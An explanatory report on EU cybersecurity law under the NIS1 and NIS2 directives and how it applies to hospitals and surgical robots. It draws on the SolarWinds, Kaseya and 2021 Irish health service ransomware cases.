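# The NIS Directive and cybersecurity duties for critical infrastructure, robots and cyber-physical systems in EU law

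## What the NIS directives are and the terms used here

The NIS directives are two European Union laws on the cybersecurity of organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals, power plants and water suppliers. NIS stands for "network and information systems". The laws require these organisations to manage the risks to their computer systems and to report serious incidents. They also require each member state to set up supervisory authorities and computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which receive the reports and help the victims. Many of these computer systems now control machines, such as surgical robots and infusion pumps in hospitals or turbines in power plants, so an attacker could cause physical harm as well as steal data. The directives place their duties on the organisations that use these machines, and it is unclear how well this protects the machines themselves.

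Directive (EU) 2016/1148, or NIS1, dates from July 2016, and lawyers widely regard it as the first EU legislation on cybersecurity, as Chiara notes in *Towards a right to cybersecurity in EU law?* (2024). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), or NIS2, replaced it. Member states had to pass national laws implementing NIS2 by 17 October 2024 and apply them from 18 October, the date given as the deadline in the European Commission's official overview, *EU cybersecurity policies*. The Commission proposed amending NIS2 on 20 January 2026 in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). National governments were still working on the proposal in May, when the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) appeared, and were still negotiating the companion regulation at the end of November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity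 Act* (2026).

### What a directive leaves to the states

Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* defines the two kinds of EU law that matter here, regulations and directives. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so once it is in force, it applies in the same terms everywhere in the EU without action by national parliaments. A directive is binding only "as to the result to be achieved" and leaves "the choice of form and methods" to national authorities. Because a directive is addressed to governments, a hospital manager who wants to know what to do has to look up the national law that carries it out.

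Passing that national law is called transposition. *Transposition*, a glossary entry on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal portal, explains that each state must adopt its measures by the directive's deadline and notify them to the Commission, which checks whether they meet the directive's aims. The Commission can take a state that misses the deadline to the Court of Justice and ask for a fine. The procedure is slow. In France, the bill to transpose NIS2 reached the floor of the National Assembly only in November 2026, two years after the deadline, according to *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l'Assemblée* (Marchive, 2026).

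Such delays matter because a directive in principle takes effect only after transposition. According to EUR-Lex's *European Union directives*, the Court of Justice makes an exception that lets a person rely on an untransposed directive against the state if its terms are unconditional, sufficiently clear and precise, and give rights to individuals. Nobody may rely on it against another private party. If an attacker took over a robot in a private clinic and injured a patient, in a country that had not transposed NIS2, the patient could not sue the clinic for breaching NIS2 itself and would have to find another claim in national law. A claim against the state would also be difficult, because it is doubtful that NIS2 gives patients such rights. Chiara, who would like EU law to recognise a right to cybersecurity, concedes that it does not currently grant individuals one.

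National laws can still differ after transposition. NIS2 is a measure of minimum harmonisation, which means that it sets a minimum standard. Under Article 5, states may adopt or keep rules "ensuring a higher level of cybersecurity", so long as those rules respect the rest of EU law. (Under maximum harmonisation, states may not go beyond the common standard.) Countries with strict rules therefore need not weaken them, but requirements can vary between countries, as they did greatly under NIS1. According to recital 4 of NIS2, national requirements under the old directive differed in their type, level of detail and method of supervision, and the question of which organisations to include was "very largely left to the discretion of the Member States". According to recital 5, a state with weak rules may become easier to attack, and the damage may spill over to its neighbours. NIS2 responds by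 including more in the minimum standard. The amendments of January 2026 would also forbid extra national requirements on certain points where the Commission has issued its own detailed rules.

### Systems and incidents in NIS2

Article 6 of NIS2 defines the terms on which the duties depend. Under Article 6(1), a "network and information system" may be an electronic communications network (such as a telephone company's), a device, or the digital data that networks and devices store, process, retrieve or transmit for their own operation, use, protection and maintenance. The relevant part for robots is point (b), on devices, which covers "any device or group of interconnected or related devices", provided that at least one of them follows a program to carry out "automatic processing of digital data".

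This definition is easy to meet. It covers an office server, an infusion pump whose chip calculates a drip rate, and a surgical robot. It does not require an internet connection or even a second device. A robot is therefore a network and information system under the law.

The directive applies to "entities" (Article 2(1)), meaning natural or legal persons that can hold rights and "be subject to obligations" (Article 6(38)). A hospital is an entity. A robot is equipment whose security the hospital has to look after, along with the payroll server and the telephones, so the robot itself has no duties, and its maker does not necessarily have any. Security means the ability to resist harmful events "at a given level of confidence" (Article 6(2)), which allows for the fact that no system can resist everything.

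An "incident", in Article 6(6), is "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of the services that network and information systems provide. These four properties are the common coin of computer security, and a surgical robot can lose any of them:

- Availability means that data and services are there when someone needs them. A robot that freezes in the middle of an operation has lost it.
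- Authenticity means that data really come from their apparent source. It fails if an intruder's commands reach the robot under the guise of the surgeon's.
- Integrity means that nobody and nothing has improperly altered the data. It fails if the surgeon's command is for two millimetres and the robot receives twenty.
- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. It fails if an outsider copies the video of the operation.

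The definition is broad as to causes. A flood in the server room can produce an incident, and so can a botched software update; no attacker is necessary. As to effects it is narrower, because it is about data and services and makes no mention of injury. If a worn gear lets the robot's arm slip, the patient may come to harm while every item of data stays correct, and one would have to argue that the slip compromised the robot's "service". If a false command reaches the robot and the surgeon stops the arm in time, nobody is hurt, and it is an incident all the same. (Whether the incident is serious enough to report is a further question, with its own test.)

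The directive does mention people elsewhere. Article 6(3) takes its definition of "cybersecurity" from an earlier regulation, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and that definition includes the protection of users and "other persons affected by cyber threats". Chiara emphasises these words, with some reason, since they extend the purpose of cybersecurity beyond the machines. But a statement of purpose is weaker than a duty. Both NIS directives rest on the treaty power in Article 114, which concerns the functioning of the internal market, and patients benefit mainly because the directives help keep hospitals running.

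### Machines that sense and act

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which networked computing controls physical parts. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) describe a generic one in *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*. The lowest level consists of sensors, which measure the physical world, and actuators, which move or change things in it. A network links them to a control system, where a human operator usually works through a screen or console. The description fits self-driving cars and smart electricity grids as well as robots.

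In a typical remote-controlled surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles. Sensors in the handles convert the movement into data, which travel over a network to the controller, a computer that calculates how much torque, or turning force, each motor in the robot's arm must apply. These motors, called actuators, move the instrument inside the patient. Other sensors in the arm measure the instrument's position so that the controller can correct any error, and a camera sends the picture back to the surgeon. This loop runs many times a second. Between the handles and the motors, the surgeon's commands exist only as data, which an attacker can change.

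This is why safety and security, once separate specialities, overlap in such machines. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja use "safety" for the risk of injury or damage from a machine's own failure or deterioration, such as a worn gear or a software bug. Security concerns harm from an attacker. An engineer can test a thousand gears, estimate how often one breaks and fit a spare. This is less effective against an attacker, who does not break things at random and may wait until both the part and the spare are exposed.

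A security failure can become a safety failure in a few steps. Suppose an intruder on the hospital's network changes one number on its way from the console to the controller. This compromises the data's integrity, so it is already an incident under Article 6(6), even though nothing has moved. If the controller cannot detect the change, it computes a torque from the false number, the motor applies that torque, and the instrument jumps. The patient's injury looks exactly like the result of a malfunction, although every mechanical part worked as designed.

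The difference between the two kinds of cause may hardly matter to an injured patient. According to Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, Danish law focuses on the harm and makes little distinction between them. EU legislation on critical services makes a different distinction. NIS2 covers cybersecurity, while Directive (EU) 2022/2557, of the same date, covers the physical security of critical organisations. This division is hard to apply to a machine whose data can injure people, and Chiara observes that connected devices with sensors and actuators tie cybersecurity to safety more closely than ever before.

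### Two senses of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" causes confusion because lawyers, security engineers and machine-learning researchers use it differently. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja define an adversarial attack broadly, as any act intended to make a system fail, whatever the technique. They prefer the term to "cyberattack" because it lets them compare adversarial failures with non-adversarial ones that may cause the same injuries. They also distinguish an attack from a failure, because an attack is an attempt that may not succeed.

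In machine learning, the word usually has a narrower meaning. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". An adversarial input, often called an "adversarial example", is one that someone has crafted to make the model give a wrong output. The change to an X-ray, for example, may be too slight for a doctor to notice. The two meanings are related, and Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cite research on adversarial inputs to support their broad definition.

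This report uses "adversarial attack" in the broad sense and "adversarial input" in the narrow one. Encrypting a hospital's records for ransom is an adversarial attack but need not involve an adversarial input. Altering a scan so that a model misses a tumour involves both. The law is harder to apply to adversarial inputs. If someone breaks into the hospital's archive and alters a stored scan, the integrity of data has clearly been compromised. If someone instead alters the object in front of the camera, the model gets the answer wrong even though the camera recorded the object accurately and no one entered a network. It is debatable whether this is "an event compromising" anything listed in Article 6(6).

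### Laws for organisations and laws for products

NIS2 binds organisations that run services, while some other EU laws bind the makers of products. In the memorandum to its 2026 proposal, the European Commission describes NIS2 as a law to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and mentions it alongside the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers the cybersecurity of products. The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and sets common standards for hardware and software. Medical devices have their own product law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (MDR), which has applied fully since May 2021 and puts extensive obligations on manufacturers. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is also mostly a product law, but it gives some duties to organisations that use AI systems.

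A surgical robot in a hospital is therefore subject to both kinds of law, with a different party responsible under each. This division makes some practical sense. The hospital can keep the robot off the network that visitors use and decide who may log in to the console, but it cannot rewrite the control software. The manufacturer, which does not run the hospital's network, can design the robot to reject commands that lack a valid digital signature. Problems arise when a weakness needs action from both, or when each assumes the other has dealt with it.

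The legal form of these acts also makes duties uneven. The product laws are regulations, so a robot's maker has the same duties wherever in the Union the robot is sold. NIS2 is a directive, so the hospital's duties depend on when its country transposed it and how far that country chose to exceed the minimum requirements. Identical robots in Denmark and France may therefore operate in hospitals with very different levels of protection.

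The separation is not complete. A manufacturer of medical devices may itself be an entity under NIS2 (Annex II lists the sector), but its duties then concern the systems it uses to run its own business, such as its factory and its update servers. Article 21(2)(d) also requires a hospital to address security in its supply chain, which gives it a reason to question manufacturers about security before it buys a robot. The European Commission reports that many organisations have met this obligation by sending their suppliers long questionnaires, each in a different format, and it now wants to issue guidelines on what to ask. A large hospital group may get a safer robot this way, but a small hospital that buys one robot from a manufacturer with few competitors will probably lack the bargaining power to do so.

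## The 2016 directive: how each state chose its essential operators

Under NIS1, each government chose which organisations the directive would bind, using a list of sectors and a test set out in the directive. The directive named no organisations itself and set no size threshold by which a hospital could tell whether it was covered. Article 5 required national authorities to finish choosing by 9 November 2018, six months after the transposition deadline, and to review their choices at least every two years. The chosen organisations became "operators of essential services" and had to secure their systems and report serious incidents. Whatever machines it ran, a hospital that the state did not choose had no such duties under the directive.

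Annex II of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016) lists seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructures, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Digital infrastructure covers only the exchange points where internet providers connect their networks, the services that translate domain names into numerical addresses, and the registries that run top-level domains such as ".de". The health sector covers healthcare providers generally, including private clinics, so every hospital in the EU was a candidate for designation as an essential operator.

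Article 5(2) then sets a test with three parts. The organisation must provide a service that is essential to critical social or economic activities, the service must depend on network and information systems, and an incident must be capable of disrupting it significantly. Each state drew up its own list of essential services, so authorities applied the first part by checking that list. Many assumed the second part was met because they thought everything now depended on computers. Most decisions therefore depended on the third. Article 6 lists factors for judging it, including the number of users, the organisation's market share, the area affected, the consequences for public safety and the availability of alternatives. For health, recital 28 suggests the number of patients a year. The directive gives no figures for these factors and does not rank them.

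The duties applied only to an operator's essential services. Recital 22 gives the example of an airport, where a state might consider runway management essential but not the shops. By the same reasoning, the duties would cover a hospital's surgical robot but not the till in its gift shop.

### The duties of an operator

Article 14(1) required operators to take "appropriate and proportionate technical and organisational measures" to manage the risks to the systems they used, taking into account the state of the art. Article 14(2) also required measures to prevent incidents and limit their impact, "with a view to ensuring the continuity of those services". Neither paragraph prescribed a particular safeguard, such as encryption or a separate network for medical devices.

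Under Article 14(3), operators had to notify the authority or the CSIRT, without undue delay, of incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of the service. Article 14(4) listed three measures of significance, namely the number of users affected, the duration and the geographical spread. These suit a power cut much better than an attack on a robot. If an intruder made a surgical robot cut an artery, but the surgeon finished the operation by hand and the other theatres carried on as usual, the incident would have affected one user, for a few minutes, in one room. A state could add other measures, since the list was not exhaustive, but on these three the hospital would probably have had nothing to report.

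The authority could demand an operator's security policies and the results of an audit, and could then issue binding instructions (Article 15). Member states set their own penalties, which Article 21 required only to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

The directive set lighter rules for "digital service providers", meaning online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. It applied to all of them except small firms, so states did not select them individually. States could not add to their duties (Article 16(10)), and authorities acted only after receiving evidence that a provider had breached those duties. The EU thus harmonised the rules for search engines more tightly than those for hospitals. The reason given in recital 57 is the cross-border nature of digital services.

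### From 20 operators to 10,897

The European Commission compared the states' choices in *Assessing the consistency of the approaches taken by Member States* (2019), published a year after the deadline for choosing operators. Only 15 of the then 28 states had sent substantial data on time. Austria, Belgium and Slovenia had still not said how many operators they had chosen, and the figures for Hungary and Romania were incomplete. The table shows figures for a selection of the other states.

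| State | Operators | Essential services listed within Annex II | Extra services listed outside Annex II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | 20 | 29 | 17 |
| Lithuania | 22 | 37 | 0 |
| Ireland | 64 | 26 | 0 |
| France | 127 | 70 | 20 |
| Denmark | 128 | 39 | 0 |
| Sweden | 326 | 27 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 470 | 34 | 0 |
| Germany | 573 | 15 | 12 |
| Portugal | 1,250 | 26 | 0 |
| Finland | 10,897 | 20 | 0 |

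Finland had nineteen times as many operators as Germany, with about a fifteenth of the population. In a footnote, the European Commission attributes this to Finland's method of identification, which produced a very large number of operators in the health sector. Finland accounts for more than two thirds of all the operators reported and raises the average from about 205 per state to 633.

The number of operators still varied widely between states after excluding Finland and adjusting for population. In energy, states had identified between 0.3 and 29 operators per million inhabitants. In banking, the range was 0.07 to 51, excluding states that had identified none, some of which argued that other EU laws already covered banks.

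Some of the differences between states were only in labelling. Estonia listed "electricity supply" as a single service, while Bulgaria split the same business into six. Other differences determined whether a company had duties. The Commission compared four national lists for railways, and only France's included the maintenance of rolling stock. A firm that serviced the computers in a train could therefore be an operator in France but have no duties in Poland. Thresholds also varied. A company managing domain names became an operator at 250,000 domains in Germany, 100,000 in Poland and 7,800 in Malta. France had no official thresholds, and one unnamed state used a formula with seven factors.

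States could also go beyond Annex II, and 11 of them did, adding services such as wastewater treatment, the 112 emergency number and national school examinations. This was lawful under minimum harmonisation, so, as the Commission made clear, a difference between two national lists did not mean that either state had broken the directive.

The Commission had little means of checking the states' choices, because NIS1 did not oblige governments to name their operators and some treated the names as classified. This secrecy also hampered the consultation between states that Article 5(4) required when an organisation provided an essential service in more than one of them. Only two states had contacted the others comprehensively.

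These totals measure how many organisations had duties, not how secure they were. A Finnish clinic on a list of nearly eleven thousand operators may have had little contact with its supervisor, and the "proportionate" measures required of a small practice may have been modest. Still, an authority could order an organisation to fix a weakness under Article 15 only if the state had first identified that organisation as an essential operator.

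### One hospital, two national rules

Imagine a hospital that treats 24,000 inpatients a year, serves a region of 200,000 people and owns one surgical robot.

Germany had rules for critical infrastructure before NIS1 and fitted the directive into them. In the University of Luxembourg's unofficial English translation, *Regulation for Determining Critical Infrastructures Pursuant to the BSI Act* (2022), Annex 5 sets the threshold for a hospital at 30,000 inpatient cases a year, or about 82 a day. The imaginary hospital falls below this threshold, so it is not critical infrastructure. The threshold does not account for how far away the next hospital is or what the robot could do to a patient.

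If the hospital reached 30,000 cases for the first time in 2018, its operator would have to establish the figure by 31 March 2019, and the hospital would become critical infrastructure on 1 April. The rules would then very likely cover the robot too, because section 1 defines a facility to include the machinery and devices it needs to provide the critical service, and section 6 includes treatment in that service.

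The definition of a single hospital can matter as much as the number of cases. According to guidance from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, a hospital's premises count together if the regional hospital plan treats them as one hospital. Two sites with 18,000 and 14,000 cases would then pass the threshold with a combined 32,000. If the plan treated them as separate hospitals, both would fall well below it, even with the same patients and robots.

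The annex sets the threshold for medicines at 4.65 million packs, which is 9.3 packs per person a year multiplied by a standard 500,000 people. It gives no such calculation for the hospital threshold of 30,000, so the reason for that figure is unclear. The hospital threshold took effect on 30 June 2017, according to the German Hospital Federation, DKG (2021), and a draft regulation of 2026 on critical facilities leaves it unchanged. The federation welcomed this and called the threshold appropriate to inpatient care, but it represents the hospitals that would have to pay for anything stricter (DKG, 2026).

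Lithuania used another kind of rule. The European Commission records a threshold of more than 145,000 inhabitants, which it classes as cross-sectoral, meaning not tied to one industry. The figure appears in a comparison of digital infrastructure, so applying it to a hospital is a slight extrapolation. If Lithuania did use it for hospitals, the imaginary hospital with the robot would meet the threshold with its 200,000 people and could become an operator. In Finland, it would almost certainly have been one.

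Lithuania's threshold of 145,000 people is about 5 per cent of its population, whereas Germany's standard 500,000 is well under 1 per cent, so Lithuania's rule was not necessarily stricter. Any threshold based on the number of people served can also miss small providers whose failure would be serious. The Commission pointed out that a clinic or an ambulance service may have few users, yet patients could die if a cyber incident stopped it working. Surgical robots raise the same difficulty, because the harm one can do to a patient does not depend on how many patients the hospital admits in a year.

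### Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom

States differed in how they supervised their operators as well as in how they chose them. Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022), in *Preventing or Mitigating Adversarial Supply Chain Attacks*, compared three countries that had implemented NIS1, including the UK, which did so before leaving the EU.

Denmark implemented the directive through several laws and binding guidance, with separate rules for each sector and, in some cases, separate authorities. Outside finance, the exact list of essential services was secret or merely implied. The UK used one instrument, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The regulations gave each sector a competent authority with powers to demand information and carry out inspections, and the UK added detailed guidance called the Cyber Assessment Framework. Ireland also used a single instrument, which allowed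 designated authorities or specially authorised officers to investigate, but ransomware still crippled the Irish health service in 2021.

The UK, Ireland and Denmark all relied on fines. In the UK, an authority could fine an operator up to £17 million (regulation 18(6)), including for ignoring its notices or failing to report an incident. Ireland's fines could reach €500,000 for a company (regulation 34). Denmark's were loosely defined and far lower. Ludvigsen and colleagues attribute this to a culture of trust and to the Danish state's tighter control of public services, where it can discipline staff or reorganise an institution without a public penalty.

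Ludvigsen and colleagues doubt that fines deter large companies and propose adding forced closure or prison for directors. They looked for existing powers of this kind and found little. Danish law lets the state dissolve a company on certain grounds, and the Danish constitution permits expropriation, but they concede that poor cybersecurity is very unlikely to lead to either. A state can also hardly close a hospital as a punishment. A more basic problem is that harsher penalties would not affect suppliers with no duties under the rules, and their own research found that none of the three countries had extended its rules to security suppliers in general.

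### SolarWinds and Kaseya

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a company they depend on. Ludvigsen and colleagues examine two such attacks and argue that NIS1 left out the companies best placed to prevent them.

SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. Between March and May 2020, customers who downloaded an Orion update received one malicious file among the legitimate ones. The file lay idle for two weeks and then opened a back door, later named Sunburst. The code first checked where it was running and erased itself if it seemed to be inside SolarWinds. Elsewhere it looked for security software, disabled what it could, and disguised its messages to the attackers as ordinary Orion traffic. The attackers could then install further tools and do almost anything they wanted. The victims included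 public authorities and wealthy companies, and the US Department of Justice confirmed that the attackers had got into its email. The security company FireEye published its discovery on 13 December 2020.

The attack on Kaseya, another American company, was cruder. Kaseya makes a program for administering computers remotely, and in July 2021 attackers exploited a vulnerability in it that had become known only days before. Relatively few businesses ran the program, but most of them used it to manage other companies' computers. This let the attackers install ransomware at many other businesses, including about 800 Coop supermarkets in Sweden, whose card payment systems stopped working.

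Ludvigsen and colleagues argue that NIS1 did not cover SolarWinds or Kaseya because neither company fits a category in Annex II and both are based in the United States. The first reason is sound, and the directive supports it more plainly than they say. Under recital 50, hardware manufacturers and software developers are neither operators of essential services nor digital service providers, and the recital refers instead to existing rules on product liability.

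The second reason is weaker. A foreign company could be an operator if it had an establishment in a member state, and under Article 18(2) a digital service provider from outside the EU had to appoint a representative there. A supplier that ran its program as a cloud service might therefore have come under NIS1 wherever its head office was. SolarWinds and Kaseya fell outside the directive mainly because of the kind of product they sold.

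Their customers' position differed between the two cases. A hospital that was an operator and used Orion remained responsible for its own network, since recital 52 applies the duties whether an operator maintains its systems itself or pays someone else to. But the malicious code had come from the real supplier through the normal channel. The hospital could have restricted what the Orion server could reach, which might have limited the damage, but it could not have inspected how SolarWinds built its updates. It would not necessarily have had to report the intrusion either, because Sunburst was stealthy and an operator whose services continued without interruption had suffered no "significant impact on the continuity" of those services.

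In the Kaseya case, NIS1 probably imposed no duties on the company that made the program or on the shops that had to close their tills. Annex II does not include food, and in 2019 Sweden had reported no services beyond the annex, though it could have added some in the next two years. States were free to include food retailing. Germany's regulation treats it as a critical service and would have applied to a large enough supermarket chain.

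So NIS1 missed the suppliers that mattered in both attacks, although states could have added such suppliers themselves, as Ludvigsen and colleagues acknowledge. Five states did extend their lists to data centres, server farms and similar infrastructure. But a single state had little reason to impose costs on a supplier that its neighbours did not regulate, especially if most of the benefit went to customers abroad.

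NIS2 addresses part of this criticism. Its Annex I adds a new sector, the management of information and communication technology for other businesses. *NIS360* (2026), a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes it among the sectors of high criticality. The sector covers managed service providers, which install, run or maintain other organisations' systems, on site or remotely (Article 6(39)), and managed security service providers, which do the same kind of work for those organisations' cybersecurity (Article 6(40)). If they are large enough, both now have their own security and reporting duties.

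In a repeat of the Kaseya attack, this would cover the businesses that used Kaseya's program to administer their clients' computers. It would cover Kaseya only if Kaseya also did such work or ran its program as a cloud service. A company like SolarWinds, which sells software that customers run themselves, is still not a managed service provider. The Cyber Resilience Act covers its products.

The new category may matter for robots because manufacturers often maintain complex machines remotely. A surgical robot is a network and information system within the meaning of NIS2, so a literal reading of Article 6(39) could make a company that services hospital robots over the internet a managed service provider, with a duty to secure the connection it uses. Under NIS1, which had no equivalent category, only the hospital was responsible for that connection, and only if its government had identified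 it as an operator of essential services.

### The Commission's own verdict

On 16 December 2020, the Commission proposed replacing NIS1, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the directive on security of network and information systems*. The review had been under way since 2019, and a draft of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) had gone to the Commission's internal scrutiny board in October 2020, so it was a coincidence that the proposal came three days after FireEye's report on Sunburst.

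For the review, officials visited all 27 remaining member states, twelve of them by video because of the pandemic, and interviewed 117 national authorities, 136 operators and 18 digital service providers. A public consultation brought in another 206 replies, a third of them from trade associations. Most of this evidence was testimony from people who ran the system or had to comply with it. The European Commission also conceded that there was no comparable data across the EU on what cybersecurity spending achieved, so the review provided better evidence of how unevenly the duties fell than of how many attacks they had stopped.

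The Commission found three main faults. Businesses in the EU had low cyber resilience, resilience varied between states and sectors, and governments had little shared knowledge of the threats they faced and no joint response to a crisis. As an example of the variation, the Commission said that one member state left certain major hospitals outside the directive, while another included almost every healthcare provider. It did not name either country, though Finland is the obvious candidate for the second.

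## The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, and demanded almost $20 million to restore it. Unlike SolarWinds and Kaseya, the HSE was an operator of essential services under NIS1, so its case shows what the directive achieved for an organisation it clearly covered.

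Most of what is known about the attack comes from PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). (Conti is the name of the ransomware.) The HSE's board commissioned the review, though the findings are critical of the HSE. PwC interviewed more than 190 people but did not repeat the forensic work of the company that had investigated the intrusion.

### Eight weeks inside the network

On 18 March 2021, an HSE employee opened an Excel file attached to an email, which infected their computer. The computer's antivirus program had not updated its list of known threats for over a year, but on 31 March it detected two tools that ransomware gangs often use: Cobalt Strike, which controls computers remotely, and Mimikatz, which steals passwords. The program was set only to monitor threats, so it recorded the tools but did not block them.

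The attackers did little in April. On 7 May they began taking over the HSE's servers, and by 12 May they had broken into seven hospitals. Six of these were voluntary hospitals, which are legally separate from the HSE but receive state funding and connect to the same national network. That network was "flat", meaning it had few internal barriers, so an intruder who entered at one point could reach most of the rest.

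Several people noticed something wrong. On 10 May, one hospital asked its security supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts. The supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus program had dealt with the threat. On 12 May, Beaumont Hospital in Dublin warned the HSE of malicious activity that seemed to come from the HSE's own servers. The HSE investigated and concluded that Beaumont was the threat to the HSE, "not the other way around". On 13 May, the HSE's antivirus supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The HSE had an emergency response service under contract but did not call it.

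The attackers also entered Beaumont and the Department of Health, but both stopped the ransomware. Beaumont reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The Department's monitoring company raised the alarm on 13 May, and the Department installed a tool that blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. Before the attack, it had tendered for a monitoring service costing €61,000 over three years, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. The HSE is much larger than the Department and would have had to pay far more for the same service. Still, PwC thinks the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had reacted to the warnings in the same way.

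The attackers launched the ransomware at about 01:00 on 14 May. Hospitals began reporting failures at 02:50, and soon after 05:00 the HSE decided to disconnect the national network. By 10:00 it was switching off all its systems, including those the ransomware had not affected.

The HSE's management told PwC that the attack had encrypted 80 per cent of the IT environment. The forensic investigators found evidence of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, including some in hospitals. The 80 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with these counts, even though PwC treats them as a minimum, because the HSE managed over 4,500 servers and 70,000 user devices. All the systems were off on 14 May, so doctors could not open patients' electronic records even on machines that had not been encrypted.

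### Why treatment stopped

PwC found no evidence that the attackers had directly compromised any medical device. However, the devices could no longer send or receive information, and some could not function without it.

The attack disrupted radiotherapy most visibly. A radiotherapy machine follows a plan that specifies where to aim the radiation and how much to give. When the network went down, hospitals could not open the plans for some cancer patients who were partway through treatment, and could not safely continue treating them without taking new images. The Comptroller and Auditor General records that treatment stopped at five centres, in Dublin, Cork and Galway, and that the health service arranged for private hospitals to take urgent patients. One hospital hired a company to check its systems and resumed critical radiotherapy within the first week.

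Hospitals could still take X-rays, but the national imaging system was offline, so staff could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Laboratories could still analyse blood, but staff had to write requests by hand and deliver both requests and results in person, which was slower and made mistakes more likely. Four maternity hospitals lost their electronic records. One surgeon telephoned a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was, but the patient had already had the operation.

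On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected. Departments that still kept paper records coped best. PwC found too little data to tell how much harm patients suffered, partly because many records from those weeks were still on paper and partly because Covid-19 was disrupting the same services.

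In NIS2's terms, the disruption was a loss of availability. A rule that protected only the machines from intruders would not have covered it, because the radiotherapy machines were intact. The duties in NIS1 suited this kind of failure better because they concerned the continuity of the whole service.

PwC notes that the attack could have been worse if, among other possibilities, the attacker had deliberately targeted medical devices or the ransomware had spread to them by itself. The HSE had no rules of its own for protecting these devices from an attack on the network and relied on their manufacturers to specify how to connect them. More than 30,000 workstations still ran Windows 7, partly because the imaging system did not officially work with Windows 10 without an upgrade that the HSE had not rolled out.

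### Recovery and cost

On 20 May, the attackers posted a link to a tool to decrypt the files. The HSE states that it paid no ransom and did not engage with them. Its security contractor checked the tool and built a more stable version, which the HSE used to restore its systems. The HSE had decrypted 47 per cent of the servers a month after the attack and 94 per cent after two months. By 21 September, 130 days after the encryption, it had recovered all the servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

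Without the attackers' decryption tool, recovery would probably have taken much longer. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and the ransomware had encrypted some of the online ones. PwC could not be confident that every health service would have recovered at all.

The Comptroller and Auditor General put the HSE's costs in 2021 at €51 million. That figure leaves out the voluntary hospitals and the time staff spent restoring systems and typing up paper records, and the auditor notes that nobody has worked out the full cost. The HSE also estimated that the security improvements PwC recommended would cost almost €657 million over seven years. In a letter to a member of parliament, the HSE (2024) gave the total cost to date as €102.1 million. Seven months later, the HSE (2025) said it had invested the same sum in cybersecurity since the attack, so the figure probably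 combines the cost of the damage with the cost of improvements that were already overdue.

### What NIS1 required of the HSE

PwC dates the HSE's status as an operator to July 2016, which must be wrong because the directive was only adopted that month and Ireland did not bring it into national law until September 2018. The HSE does confirm the status itself in its cybersecurity strategy for 2024 to 2027.

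As an operator, the HSE had to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. PwC assessed it against the 28 safeguards that the firm considers most effective against ransomware and found high-risk gaps in 25. PwC's checklist is not a legal test, but the HSE had only about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, two of them students, and nobody monitored its antivirus alerts around the clock. It is difficult to see how this was appropriate for an organisation with 70,000 devices and 54 acute hospitals.

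One failure needs no interpretation. Operators had to submit a return every year on their compliance with the NIS rules, and the HSE had not completed one since 2019. The manager whose job included reviewing the security of its essential systems had moved to work on the Covid-19 vaccination system. (That system was offline for only a few hours.)

The Irish regulations implementing NIS1, published in the Irish Statute Book as *S.I. No. 360 of 2018* (2018), allowed the regulator to use security assessments, compliance notices and prosecutions. A missing return was an obvious reason to use these powers, but it is unclear whether the regulator ever did, before or after the attack. The state auditor's account of the costs includes €2.6 million in legal fees but no fine. Ireland's maximum fine of €500,000 was about 1 per cent of what the attack cost the HSE in 2021, and any fine would have come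 out of the health budget.

A compliance notice might have done more good than a fine, because the HSE already knew about many of its weaknesses. In 2018, its internal auditors reported that some servers in the imaging system ran software that the supplier had stopped supporting three years earlier. By the time of the attack, the HSE had put the probability of a serious cyber incident at 75 per cent in its risk register. A presentation to the board in November 2020 described several of the gaps, but according to PwC nobody fully explained how serious they were. The HSE's IT budget for 2021 was €202 million, less than 1 per cent of its total budget. A compliance notice would have given its managers a stronger case for more money, though even then the HSE could not have replaced 30,000 workstations in a few months.

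These were failures of enforcement, but NIS1 also had gaps. Its reporting duty depended on disruption to services, and the HSE's services ran normally from 18 March until the night of 14 May. The HSE therefore probably had no duty to report anything, even though intruders were in the systems of seven hospitals. The Irish regulations allowed voluntary notification, and the Department of Health alerted the National Cyber Security Centre on 13 May, hours before the ransomware was deployed.

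Another gap in NIS1 was that it placed duties on each operator separately, although a weakness in any connected hospital endangered all the others. The HSE could not require every organisation on its network to adopt particular safeguards. PwC recommended a "code of connection", a set of minimum standards that an organisation must meet before joining the network. The law was only partly to blame, because nothing in NIS1 prevented the HSE from negotiating such a code earlier.

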